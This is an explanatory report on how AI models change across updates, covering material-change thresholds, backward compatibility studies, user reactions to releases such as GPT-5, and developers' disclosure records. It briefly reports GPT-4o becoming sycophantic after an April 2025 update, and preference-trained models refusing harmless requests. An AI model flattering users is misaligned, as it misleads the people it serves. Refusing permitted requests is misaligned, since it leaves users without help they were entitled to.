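Comparing with the last version did not stop the steady decline. Comparing with the first version failed in the other simulation, because once the software had become much better than the original, it could lose most of the gain and still pass. Comparing with every approved version worked in both simulations but slowed progress. In a further simulation with large, rapid improvements, this policy gave an average score of 75 percent over the whole period, while comparing only with the last version gave 77 percent.

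These policies are for deciding whether to approve an update, whereas a disclosure rule has to reflect what users expect. If change is measured from release, even an update that changed nothing would require another notice after the fourth update in the example, because the assistant would still be 0.08 from its original state. And if the provider restored the original behaviour after the fifth update, the distance would be zero and users would not be notified, although they might have adjusted to the decline. Measuring from the last version that users were told about would solve both problems. The fourth update would require a notice, but the fifth would not. Restoring the original behaviour would require another notice, because correct formatting would rise by 0.08 from the new baseline.

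Old results can also become a poor baseline because the work changes. If customers send harder requests, the success rate may fall even though the assistant is the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that the usual protection against accumulating errors assumes that the data do not shift over time. When Feng and colleagues simulated conditions in which the better of two versions kept changing, their strictest type of policy ended with software that scored 63 percent, while the original version would have scored 77 percent. A provider can reduce this problem by rerunning the baseline version on current tasks. For medical software, Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could also do a full review every few years.

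### Weights, gains and losses

The update with a distance of 0.08 would not always require disclosure if the provider calculated the distance differently:

| Method | Result | Above 0.06? |
|---|---|---|
| Add all changes equally | 0.08 | Yes |
| Count improvements at half their size | 0.07 | Yes |
| Ignore improvements | 0.06 | No |
| Use only the largest change | 0.05 | No |

Ferrario and Hatherley allow different weights for different measures, and heavier weights for declines than for improvements. In their view, no single set of measures and thresholds suits every system, so the provider has to justify and document its choices case by case.

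Improvements are worth counting as material changes. They can make users' habits of checking an assistant's work outdated, and a better score in one area can come with a change that breaks a customer's software. An improvement in a dangerous ability is itself a risk. But a company that only wants to avoid a drop in quality could reasonably ignore improvements.

Equal weights also understate rare problems. If wrongful refusals doubled from 4 to 8 percent, the distance would be only 0.04, too small to trigger a notice. A tenfold rise in a serious error, from one case in 10,000 to one in 1,000, would add less than 0.001 to the distance. The provider would have to give such errors a very large weight or a separate limit.

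An average can also stay the same while some users get worse results. Suppose one user in ten writes in a language for which the success rate falls from 90 to 70 percent, while for everyone else it rises from 90 to 92.2 percent. The overall rate stays at 90 percent, so the distance is zero. Ferrario and Hatherley's example of software for treating strokes involves a similar shift for older patients. Detecting such a shift requires the profile to include separate measures for the groups that an update might affect.

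*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a definition of material change for US government agencies that use AI to make or support decisions, for instance about disability benefits. An agency would set a limit in advance on how much an update may change outcomes such as the approval rate. It would also consider whether the update affects some groups differently, alters the model's basic design, or changes the reasons behind decisions. For example, a new version that relied on medical evidence instead of work history might approve the same share of applications, but applicants would need to send different documents. After a material change, the agency would have to update its public record of the system, give notice and explain the expected effects.

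### Abilities that start from zero

A profile chosen before release has no entry for an ability that nobody expected. When an assistant gains a browser tool and can send emails, its scores for completed tasks, formatting and refusals may all stay the same, in which case the distance between its old and new profiles is zero.

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, discusses a related case in which a provider retrains software that sorts emergency department patients by priority, and adds fairness requirements and a feature that explains each decision. Accuracy stays stable, so a profile that measured only accuracy would show no change. But the explanations become useless to the clinicians, and many of them think they now have a different system. Ferrario argues that the provider has changed the list of commitments itself, so the system no longer counts as the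 same one unless the provider had planned these changes from the start. By the same reasoning, an assistant that needs a new entry in its profile has changed materially, whatever its other scores are.

Abraham and Bucknall deal with the problem more directly, because a new tool sets off the component trigger and a new dangerous ability sets off the capability trigger. But calling an ability "absent before" still requires a threshold. If a model fails at a task in all 50 attempts, its true success rate could still be almost 6 percent, so a later version that succeeds a few times in 50 may be no better at the task.

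### Measurement noise

Chance affects the distance more than it affects a single score. Random gains and losses in different measures do not cancel out, because the formula adds them all as positive numbers. Suppose a provider tests the three measures in the example on 500 items each, and uses new items for every version. If the assistant has not changed, the average distance will be about 0.036, and about 8 percent of comparisons will exceed the threshold of 0.06. With 30 similar measures, the average distance from chance would be about 0.36. A threshold therefore makes sense only for a particular set of measures and a particular test size. Running both versions on the same items reduces this random variation.

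Levels have a similar weakness. Ferrario and Hatherley prefer them to a smooth scale because small fluctuations within a level have no consequences, but fluctuations across a boundary matter more than they would on a smooth scale. An assistant whose true accuracy is exactly 90 percent would fall below a 90 percent boundary in almost half of all tests.

A rule also has to specify whether the provider must give notice when a test is inconclusive. If the provider may stay silent, it has a reason to keep its tests small. Requiring notice unless an equivalence test rules out a distance above the threshold gives the provider a reason to test thoroughly.

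### Tuning to the test

Once crossing a threshold has consequences, developers have a reason to keep the measured behaviours steady while other behaviours change. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this, and suggest changing the benchmarks regularly or letting qualified outsiders use prompts that the developer has not seen. They expect these measures to reduce the problem but not end it. When the test items change, the old baseline results can no longer be used for comparison, so the tester also has to run the baseline version on the new items.

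The problem can arise even if a developer is honest, because each time it sees detailed results from a test, it learns something about the items, and later versions may do better on them without being better in general. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* for medical software, where new test data are often hard to collect. They propose telling the developer only whether each update passed.

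A developer can use even a pass or fail result to choose its next update. With five updates, there are 31 possible tests, depending on the earlier results. A simple correction would divide the permitted 5 percent chance of error by 31, leaving about 0.16 percent for each test, but many good updates would then fail. Feng and colleagues therefore transfer a successful update's share of the permitted error to later tests, and use the fact that successive versions tend to be similar. In their simulations, this approved considerably more good updates while still limiting the chance of approving a bad one.

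This works only if someone other than the developer holds the test items. Under Ferrario and Hatherley's rule, the provider measures its own system, with a written record as the safeguard. If an update falls below the threshold and the provider doesn't tell users, the provider is responsible for that decision, and reviewers can examine it later.

### Choosing the number

None of the three proposals includes results from real updates, so there is no evidence yet that 0.06, or any other figure, separates changes that matter from those that don't. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest that a provider could derive the boundaries between levels from old measurements and people's judgements of how well the system was working. A provider could set the disclosure threshold in a similar way, by calculating the distance for each past update and checking which updates led to complaints, broken software or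 new tests by customers. A threshold that would have missed the formatting change that stopped most of GPT-4's code from running in June 2023 is too high for customers who run such code automatically.

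## What happens to users and staff when an assistant changes under them?

People, like customers' software, come to depend on an assistant's behavior. They learn when they can trust it and when they should check its work, and an update can make that knowledge wrong even if the new version is better.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts whether patients will have to return to hospital. The system is right 95 percent of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. Then the developer releases a version that is right 98 percent of the time but makes mistakes with elderly patients. Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients and checks the predictions only for younger ones. The doctor could catch all 50 of the old version's mistakes if they were all with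 younger patients, but would miss all 20 of the new version's mistakes if they were all with elderly patients.

### How people learn when to rely on an AI

A mental model is a person's working idea of what a system does well and badly. People build it mostly by using the system and seeing the results. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants learned from repeated experience how to interpret an AI's statements of confidence. The researchers explain this as two adjustments after each result, one to the person's general trust in the AI and one to the weight they give its stated confidence. Some people also run their own small tests. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) describes participants who tried the AI on moves where the right choice seemed obvious, to decide how to use it later.

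What users have learned about an assistant can go out of date even if its accuracy stays the same. *Rel-A.I* (2024) found that people relied less on the same expression of confidence when it came from a model that usually sounded sure than from one that usually sounded hesitant. When a confident assistant says "probably", users can take it as a sign that the answer needs checking. If an update makes the assistant say "probably" in most of its answers, the word no longer distinguishes the doubtful ones, and users who still check whenever they see it will waste time on good answers.

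### Update opacity

Users could adjust more quickly if they understood what had changed. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) introduced the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts can't tell from inspecting a model why it now gives a different output for the same input.

Suppose a diagnostic program is updated and then gives a patient a different diagnosis from the one it gave an earlier patient with the same symptoms and history. The doctor can't assume the newer diagnosis is right, since an update can improve a program overall and still make it worse for some patients. Hatherley warns that tired doctors may defer to the new version anyway. Staff who work at two hospitals may get conflicting diagnoses at the same time if each hospital updates its own copy of the program separately.

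Ordinary tools for explaining an AI's output describe only the current version, so they don't solve this. Hatherley suggests developing tools that explain why two versions treated similar cases differently. But like existing explanations, these would probably be approximations, and a plausible but wrong one could make doctors overconfident.

Human experts also change their minds, often without telling anyone, but Hatherley argues that a program may affect millions of decisions at once and can't be questioned about a change the way a colleague can. Unexplained changes by people also cause trouble. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, advice on protective equipment in hospitals changed often and without clear reasons, which left many doctors confused and distrustful.

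Ferrario and Hatherley distinguish three causes of update opacity. The developer may have kept no usable record of the change, the record may be out of the user's reach (for example, in another department's technical files), or the user may find it too technical or too long to use. Even staff who notice a problem may lack the time or authority to get a second opinion. These arguments are based on how hospitals work, and neither paper measured how clinical staff coped with an actual update. The best experimental evidence comes from a much simpler setting.

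### A more accurate partner and a worse team

Bansal and colleagues built an online game in which people sorted boxes with help from an AI called Marvin. They recruited players through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. For each box, Marvin said whether it was defective, and the player either accepted this or chose "compute", which always gave the correct answer but earned nothing:

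| | Accept Marvin's answer | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| **Marvin is right** | Gain 4 cents | 0 |
| **Marvin is wrong** | Lose 16 cents | 0 |

The researchers chose the defective boxes at random, so players could not get good at sorting boxes. They could only learn which boxes Marvin got wrong, for instance every box that was both blue and square.

At first, Marvin was right 80 percent of the time. A player who always accepted its answers would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), while one who knew exactly when to accept would earn 3.2 cents a box (0.8 × 4).

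Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85 percent of the time. For some players the update was compatible, meaning it introduced no new errors. For example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For others it was incompatible, because Marvin now failed on boxes it had previously got right. Players with the compatible update did better than they would have with the old Marvin, while those with the incompatible update did worse, even though their Marvin was also more accurate. Their results levelled off again once they had learned its new weaknesses.

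The payments explain why old habits were so costly. Suppose all the new version's errors are on boxes that the player has learned to accept. Out of every 100 boxes, the player still accepts 80, of which Marvin now gets 65 right and 15 wrong:

65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents

Before the update, a user with the same habits earned 320 cents. A user who learned the new weaknesses perfectly would earn 85 × 4, or 340 cents. So the better version adds at most 20 cents per 100 boxes, while failing to notice the change costs 300.

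The size of the loss depends on the rules of the game, in which one mistake cancelled the gain from four correct answers. The loss would be smaller in work where mistakes do less harm. But players saw the result after every box, while a doctor may not find out for weeks that a prediction was wrong, and would then take much longer to adjust.

### Measuring compatibility

Bansal and colleagues also proposed a compatibility score for comparing an old version with a new one:

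C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

A compatibility score of 1 means the update has broken nothing that used to work. The score equals one minus the negative flip rate as Sheng and Lu calculate it. In the earlier example with 870 test items, the old version got 696 right and the new one got 639 of those right, so the compatibility score is 639 / 696, or 0.92.

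The researchers trained programs to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults to find out how compatible ordinary updates are. The first version of each program was trained on 200 examples and the second on 5,000. The second version was always better overall, but compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. In the worst case, the second version failed on 60 percent of the cases that the first had got right. These updates were unusually drastic, since developers rarely replace a program with one trained on 25 times as much data.

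The score counts every lost success equally, but a new error does most harm where users have stopped checking. If a doctor always checks predictions for children, a new weakness with children will cause few bad decisions. But a developer with millions of users can't know each person's habits, so the practical aim is to preserve as many old successes as possible.

### Training updates to preserve old successes

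Ordinary training penalises a model for its errors and takes no account of what the previous version got right. Bansal and colleagues added an extra penalty for new errors:

total penalty = L + λ × D

Here L is the ordinary penalty for all errors, and D is the part of it from cases the old version got right. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much these new errors count. At first, raising λ made the updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but very high compatibility could greatly reduce accuracy. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), the fuller version of the study, reports that developers could choose from a range of compromises between compatibility and accuracy on all three prediction tasks.

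*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) extended this work to programs that classify text and found that even very small changes in training caused negative flips. It reduced them by training the new model partly to imitate the old one.

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, applied the idea to larger language models. Companies often adapt a general model to one job by training an adapter, a small set of additional weights, which they have to retrain when the general model changes. In the researchers' method, the new adapter learned from the ordinary new version when it predicted the next token correctly, and otherwise from the old version.

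| Update and test | Negative flips: ordinary training | Negative flips: MUSCLE | Accuracy: ordinary training | Accuracy: MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, language understanding | 10.3% | 6.1% | 72.9% | 79.5% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, school mathematics | 5.9% | 4.2% | 48.2% | 50.7% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, language understanding | 3.1% | 3.3% | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, school mathematics | 2.0% | 2.0% | 30.0% | 27.0% |

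Negative flips here are a share of all test items. The method worked best in the first row, where the ordinary update had barely changed accuracy but had turned about one answer in ten from right to wrong. Accuracy also rose, perhaps because the adapter combined knowledge from the two versions. In the last row, the old model could solve only 3.4 percent of the problems, so there was little to gain from imitating it. Doing so prevented almost no flips and lowered accuracy by 3 points.

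Echterhoff and colleagues also see value in a new model repeating the old model's wrong answer when it can't give a right one, because users may have learned to work around a familiar mistake. But this could prolong a harmful error.

Flips also occur when developers train a model to give answers that people prefer. A model that learns to refuse dangerous requests may start to refuse harmless ones, such as a request to discuss the toughest questions in the world. In *FlipGuard*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) pulled a model back towards its earlier behaviour only when training seemed to have made an answer worse. As judged by GPT-4 Turbo, this method made a smaller share of answers worse than ordinary preference training did in all eight comparisons. It made a larger share better in six, but in one of the others that share dropped from 50.0 to 44.1 percent, so reducing regressions also meant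 losing some of the improvement.

Another approach is to keep the old version running. Sheng and Lu tried sending the new model's riskiest questions back to the old one. The best warning sign depended on the task. The new model's confidence was the best guide for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while for harder mathematics and programming it often helped to measure how differently the two models rated the same answer. For a system that searches documents, *RAGFlip* describes keeping the old search results alongside the new ones. This preserves every passage the old search would have found, but the model may have to read up to twice as much text.

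Fully restoring the old version can cause more disruption than the update did. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) used models to judge whether documents answered a search query. When the model changed from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, 6.7 percent of the judgements that had been right became wrong. When it changed back, 21.8 percent did. By the time a developer restores an old version, some users will have adjusted to the new one and will have to adjust again.

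All these language-model experiments counted answers. Unlike the game Bansal and colleagues used, they did not test whether people work better with a more compatible assistant.

### Reactions to major releases on Reddit

Evidence about large numbers of real users comes mostly from what they write in public. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou collected 668,063 posts written between October 2022 and December 2025 in 20 Reddit communities about AI for *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026). They used a language model to identify which assistants each post mentioned and whether its author was positive, neutral or negative about them. On 150 posts that people had also labelled, the model's labels matched the majority label 82 percent of the time.

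The researchers then compared posts from before and after each major release. They used equal periods on both sides, such as 46 days for OpenAI and 25 for DeepSeek. The table shows how the shares of positive and negative posts changed, in percentage points:

| Release | Positive | Negative | Prominent topics after the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 | Programming with Claude Code |
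| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 | Loss of GPT-4o, disrupted work |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 | Unmet expectations, Grok's human-like manner, Elon Musk |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 | Errors and failed access, but also praise for the model |

The reaction to GPT-5 is the clearest example of what happens when a company replaces an assistant people are used to. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Some people wrote that they had lost a companion, and others wrote that their methods for writing or programming no longer worked. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, found the same two concerns in about 1,500 posts on X, where users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI soon gave paying users access to GPT-4o again. Complaints on Reddit about the forced change faded after GPT-5.1 came out, though narrower criticisms continued.

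Some of the anger was about how the company had handled the change. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 #keep4o posts by theme. In about 30 percent, people described their experiences with GPT-4o or judged the company's response. Another 7 percent were mainly about how the model was replaced, such as the notice period and the available alternatives.

The other releases show that users may react to an update for reasons other than the model's quality. DeepSeek R1 had the worst result in the study largely because so many people tried to use it that the service kept failing. Posts that mentioned only R1 rose from 119 before the release to 2,253 afterwards, so the posts from the two periods probably came from different groups of people. When GPT-4o itself came out in May 2024, the share of posts about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 percentage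 points. Many people were asking why they couldn't yet use the live voice and video features that OpenAI had demonstrated.

Reddit users are also likely to be more technical and more interested in AI than most assistant users. Because the study looked at public releases, it could not separate the effect of a new model from the effect of the publicity around it.

### Reviews of a companion app

App store reviews include a rating as well as an opinion, and may record which version of the app the reviewer had. In *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, Munira and Manikonda (2026) used such reviews to study Character AI, an app in which people chat with invented characters. They collected 210,840 reviews posted on Google Play between May 2023 and September 2025. About a quarter gave the app one or two stars.

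They compared each version's average rating with that of the version before it and counted a change of more than 0.3 stars as a "shock". Ratings rose and fell repeatedly, and the falls were often larger than the rises. Recurring complaints in the negative reviews were about content filters, login problems, advertising, technical faults, missing features and characters that seemed to have become repetitive or forgetful. Common phrases included "bring back old C.AI" and "worse every update". Some reviewers also worried about addiction or mental health.

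The threshold of 0.3 stars is too low to pick out unusual updates, because the average change from one version to the next was roughly the same size. The threshold also isn't adjusted for the number of reviews. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 stars and each version has 50 reviews, the standard error of the difference between two versions' average ratings is √(1.5² / 50 + 1.5² / 50), or 0.3 stars, so two equally popular versions could easily differ by that much.

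An app's version number is also a poor guide to changes in the model behind it. The company can change the model on its own servers without releasing a new app, and a new app may change only the layout. The study is therefore weak evidence that particular updates caused the complaints, though it is good evidence of what dissatisfied users complain about. Munira and Manikonda did not follow the same people from one version to the next, and they note that people who choose to write reviews may differ from other users.

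### Abilities that people do not try

Users are less likely to complain about an ability they don't know they have. Someone who learned in 2025 that ChatGPT couldn't see their iCloud calendar may still be copying appointments into the chat by hand, even though they have been able to connect the calendar since October 2026.

People who trust an assistant too much will eventually run into its mistakes, but people who trust it too little may not find out, because they never see the good work it would have done. Trusting too little hardly mattered in the game with Marvin, where a player who kept the old habits after a compatible update would have earned 3.2 cents a box instead of 3.4. It matters far more if the alternative to asking the assistant is an hour of work.

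No one seems to have directly measured how long people leave a new ability unused. The nearest evidence is in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which studied how people respond to feedback about an AI. It separates three ways they can fail to adjust: their stated opinion of the AI may not change, may change too little, or may change while they go on relying on the AI exactly as before. The paper suggests several possible reasons, including that early experiences anchor later judgements and that one more result has little effect after many others. If the same holds for updates, an office worker who has often seen an assistant ruin a spreadsheet may read that the new version is better, believe it, and still do the spreadsheet by hand.

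People can take up a new ability quickly if a product makes it obvious. Claude 4 launched alongside the general release of Claude Code. Rahimzadeh and colleagues read samples of posts and found that 64 of 100 on the topics that grew after the release mentioned Claude Code, compared with 13 of 100 on the topics that shrank. But these were enthusiasts discussing a tool built for one purpose, whereas an office worker with a general assistant gets no such hint about which old tasks to try again.

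### How far complaints are a sign of real change

Users have sometimes noticed problems that a developer's tests missed, as with Claude Code in 2026. But users also often complain when nothing has gone wrong. In the Reddit study, 38 percent of posts were negative and 20 percent were positive. The negative share of posts about OpenAI rose from 27 percent in late 2022 to 46 percent in late 2025, while its models became far more capable. The general level of dissatisfaction is therefore useless as a measure of ability, and a sudden rise is more informative than a high level.

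A sudden rise in complaints after an update is often a false alarm. Suppose that one update in ten causes a real regression, and that complaints surge after 80 percent of the harmful updates and 20 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 100 updates, a surge would follow 8 of the 10 harmful ones and 18 of the 90 harmless ones. Only 8 of the 26 surges, or 31 percent, would follow a harmful update. That is still three times the usual 10 percent risk, which is enough to justify more tests but not withdrawing the update.

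Users can also notice a real change and describe it wrongly. In 2023, people who said that GPT-4 was losing its abilities had probably noticed changes in its habits and formatting. Many #keep4o campaigners said that the newer models were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the claim that these models had lost empathy and rejected it. The campaigners may still have noticed a real difference, since a model's style can change while its empathy score stays the same.

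Specific complaints are the most useful because someone can check them. A report that Claude Code had become forgetful pointed towards its deleted reasoning, whereas "worse every update" gives an engineer nothing to test. Several similar reports from people using the same version under the same conditions would be stronger evidence than a much larger number of angry posts.

A lack of complaints is reassuring only about faults that users can see and dislike. Few people would notice a small rise in convincing but false answers. The doctor in the first example would have no reason to complain about the new version until some of the elderly patients came back.

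## What do developers now disclose about changes?

Users who suspect that an assistant has changed could check the developer's own record, if that record were complete. Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, was an attempt to find out how complete such records are. It covers nine companies that offer their own models through an API (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosting services, such as AWS Bedrock and Together AI, which run models from several developers.

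### The Silent Updates Scorecard

The scorecard has 29 questions about each developer, such as whether it keeps a changelog, how much notice it gives before withdrawing a model, and whether its terms allow benchmarking. One person answered all of them from public documents and ordinary API access, and saved the evidence for each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores but did not score the developers independently, so another rater might have changed some counts by one or two. The zeros are more reliable because the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting them.

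| What the developer provides | Developers |
|---|---|
| A public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
| Terms of service that leave room for benchmarking | 3 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Safety-related changes marked in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot that its chatbot is running | 0 of 7 |
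| A way for outsiders to match a served model to its published evaluation | 0 of 9 |

Cohere and AI21 have no comparable chatbot, so the question about chatbots applies to only seven developers.

OpenAI scored highest, with 23 out of 37 points, and Meta lowest, with 8. A low score means outsiders can't check what a company is doing, not that it is doing anything wrong. Most developers publish a good deal about the safety of their models but very little that connects this information to the version a customer is using. Abraham and Bucknall also found that changelogs cover new models and prices much more consistently than changes to existing models.

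### Ten releases under one name

Much can change behind an alias even when the developer keeps a public record, as with DeepSeek's deepseek-chat. DeepSeek has offered the alias since May 2024, and it covered ten releases over nineteen months. When the company released its V2.5 model, it moved both deepseek-chat and its programming alias, deepseek-coder, to the new model. It kept both names so that customers' existing software would still work.

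DeepSeek listed all ten releases in its notes, so they were not silent updates, but nothing in a customer's own software would have shown the changes. A company that tested its product once a year would have gone through about six releases between tests.

### Matching a model to its safety tests

A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks. It is useful to customers only if the developer tested the model they are using. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't state which one OpenAI tested.

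Anthropic comes closest to linking its evaluation results to the version customers use. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, which customers can call by name. But some of the results for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those figures don't describe the released version.

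Abraham and Bucknall set a strict standard for a full match. A snapshot name in the API's response doesn't meet it, because the developer supplies that name and outsiders can't check that the weights, system prompt and filters are the ones the developer tested. A customer who trusts the developer just needs the same exact name to appear in the system card and the API, but only Anthropic provided this.

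Developers can also revise system cards after publishing them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) came out with the model on 23 April. According to *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), OpenAI updated the card the next day, when the model became available in the API, to describe additional safeguards. Anyone who cites a system card should give the date of the version used.

A developer's announcements may also be wrong for customers who get its models through another company. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but AWS Bedrock listed it for another 143 days. Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters to OpenAI's models by default, so a model can refuse a request on Azure that it would answer through OpenAI's own API.

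### Restrictions on outside testing

Customers can run their own tests instead of relying on a developer's word, but the terms of service may restrict this. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to build competing products. Abraham and Bucknall count all six as restricting outside tests, because a company could plausibly apply the broader clauses to benchmarking. The risk is probably small for a hospital that tests an assistant for its own use, and greater for a rival developer. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and news reports mentioned benchmarking among its concerns.

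A company can publish a lot and still restrict testing. Cohere earned 63 percent of the points available to it, the highest share of any developer, but it prohibits benchmarking. Together AI also prohibits benchmarking, although it is the only one of the seven hosts that publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model.

Another host, Replicate, identifies each version exactly by a content hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the version's files. Changing even one weight would almost certainly produce a different code. A tester can record the code and later request the same version, or notice that the current version has a different code. The tester still has to trust Replicate to run the version it names. But a developer could put such a code in both its system card and its API responses without revealing anything useful about the weights, and an auditor with access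 to the company's servers could then check it.

### What release notes leave out

Few users read system cards, so they are more likely to learn about a change from release notes. The table below compares recent announcements from several sources. OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes cover the whole product, while Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces OpenAI's separate notes on models. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) is a longer announcement of a single update, and Anthropic's *Release notes* cover the Claude apps.

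| Announcement | What is new or better | What is worse or gone | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 6 August 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol | Fewer factual errors, more focused answers | Not stated | Plus and Pro subscribers, in Chat only |
| Anthropic, 1 September 2026: Claude Fable 5.1 | "Most advanced" for coding and knowledge work | Not stated | Not stated |
| Releasebot, 29 October 2026: GPT-6 | More concise, less flattering answers | Not stated | Free, Go and signed-out users; Plus and Pro subscribers only after they reach a limit |
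| OpenAI, 10 November 2026: ChatGPT Voice | Nothing new; most people already use GPT-Live | Two older voice modes, from 11 December | People who still use those modes |
| OpenAI, 17 November 2026: GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Models for complex work and for everyday tasks | Not stated | Users of Work and Codex; Chat unchanged |

OpenAI says fairly precisely who gets a change. This is useful because, as The Decoder pointed out in August, free users get a weaker model, though many people assume that everyone has the same ChatGPT. OpenAI also publishes *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* for organisations. In October 2026, it used these notes to tell affected Enterprise customers that they could no longer create new custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose).

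Developers announce the removal of a feature more readily than a loss of quality. In the voice announcement, OpenAI gave a month's notice and said it would keep the older system for live video and screen sharing, which GPT-Live couldn't yet handle. A removal has a date and everyone who used the feature will notice it, while a loss of quality may affect only some users, and the developer may not know about it.

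The August update to GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a change that improves answers for most people can make them worse for others. OpenAI's example is a user who asks whether they can cycle to San Francisco's Ocean Beach without getting soaked. The older model, GPT-5.5 Instant, covered rain, wind and temperature, and mentioned an official warning about high surf and rip currents. The new answer is much shorter and leaves out the warning. OpenAI called it the stronger answer because it kept only what the rider needed. That is fair for someone who only wants to stay dry, but for someone who planned to swim, the warning would have been the most important part. The announcement doesn't mention this drawback of shorter answers.

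OpenAI also reported that, in an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, responses with at least one factual error were 68 percent less common with the new GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. The announcement gives neither error rate, so the share of faulty responses might have fallen from 50 percent to 16, or from 5 percent to 1.6. The comparison also doesn't help subscribers who were already using the earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, because it leaves that version out. OpenAI stated clearly that it had changed the model in Chat but not in Work and Codex, so one name now covered two versions.

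Even a clear notice can be in the wrong place. OpenAI announced the GPT-6 update of 29 October, which reduced flattery for free users, in its notes on models. The main ChatGPT release notes had only one entry for that day, about usage limits on paid plans.

Google's monthly list of Gemini app features similarly emphasizes what is new. *Find out what's new in the Gemini app in November's Gemini Drop* (Google, 2025) advertised Gemini 3's "sharper reasoning" alongside tools for blending images and designing posters. Google's model cards contain more detailed comparisons. Abraham and Bucknall found that the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports how the model's refusals and other safety results differ from those of Gemini 3 Pro.

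### Changes visible only in the system prompt

Anthropic's note on Fable 5.1 is one sentence long and links to a blog post. Some of the differences users were most likely to run into were in the system prompt, which Anthropic publishes separately for each model. Willison (2026) compared the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. In the new prompt, Anthropic instructs Claude not to reproduce any part of a song's lyrics unless they were published before 1929, and not to draw well-known characters. If a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, Claude should recognise Sonic, decline, and offer an original character instead. Claude did this when Willison tried the request.

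For that parent, the update is a regression in behaviour, even though the model can presumably still draw a hedgehog. Willison suspects that the rule on lyrics was a response to a lawsuit by music publishers, which had been in the news a few days earlier. Anthropic also told Claude to keep its answers brief, and dropped instructions not to thank people for reaching out or encourage them to keep talking.

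Developers can also change a system prompt without releasing a new model. Anthropic updated the one for Claude Haiku 4.5 on 18 January 2026, three months after the model came out. The old and new prompts are both public, but the app's release notes have no entry for that date. Willison built a program that checks the published prompts every day and uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to summarise the differences. He chose a model other than Claude partly because Claude's own instructions might influence its summaries.

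Comparing published system prompts covers only part of the assistant. Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or for Cowork, its tool for office work, so outsiders could not have found the 25-word limit that damaged Claude Code in April 2026 this way. The prompts published for the apps also leave out the extra instructions Claude receives for features such as memory and web search.

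Asking the assistant what has changed is unreliable. In the published prompt for Fable 5, Anthropic warns Claude that its information about the company's products may be out of date. When people ask questions such as how to do something in the app, Claude is supposed to say it doesn't know and refer them to the support website.

### OpenAI's promise to announce subtle changes

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI later admitted that it had not actively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. Its release notes had mentioned "subtle changes" that made the model "more proactive", which gave users no reason to expect flattery. On 2 May, OpenAI promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, even subtle ones, and to explain their known limitations.

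OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that it has often kept the first part of this promise. Ten days after making it, OpenAI announced a small change to GPT-4o's instructions, meant to make the model use the image tool when someone asked for a picture. In March 2026, it announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe". Some entries from before the promise were much less informative. The November 2024 entry for GPT-4o mini stated only that OpenAI had updated the model and which users had it.

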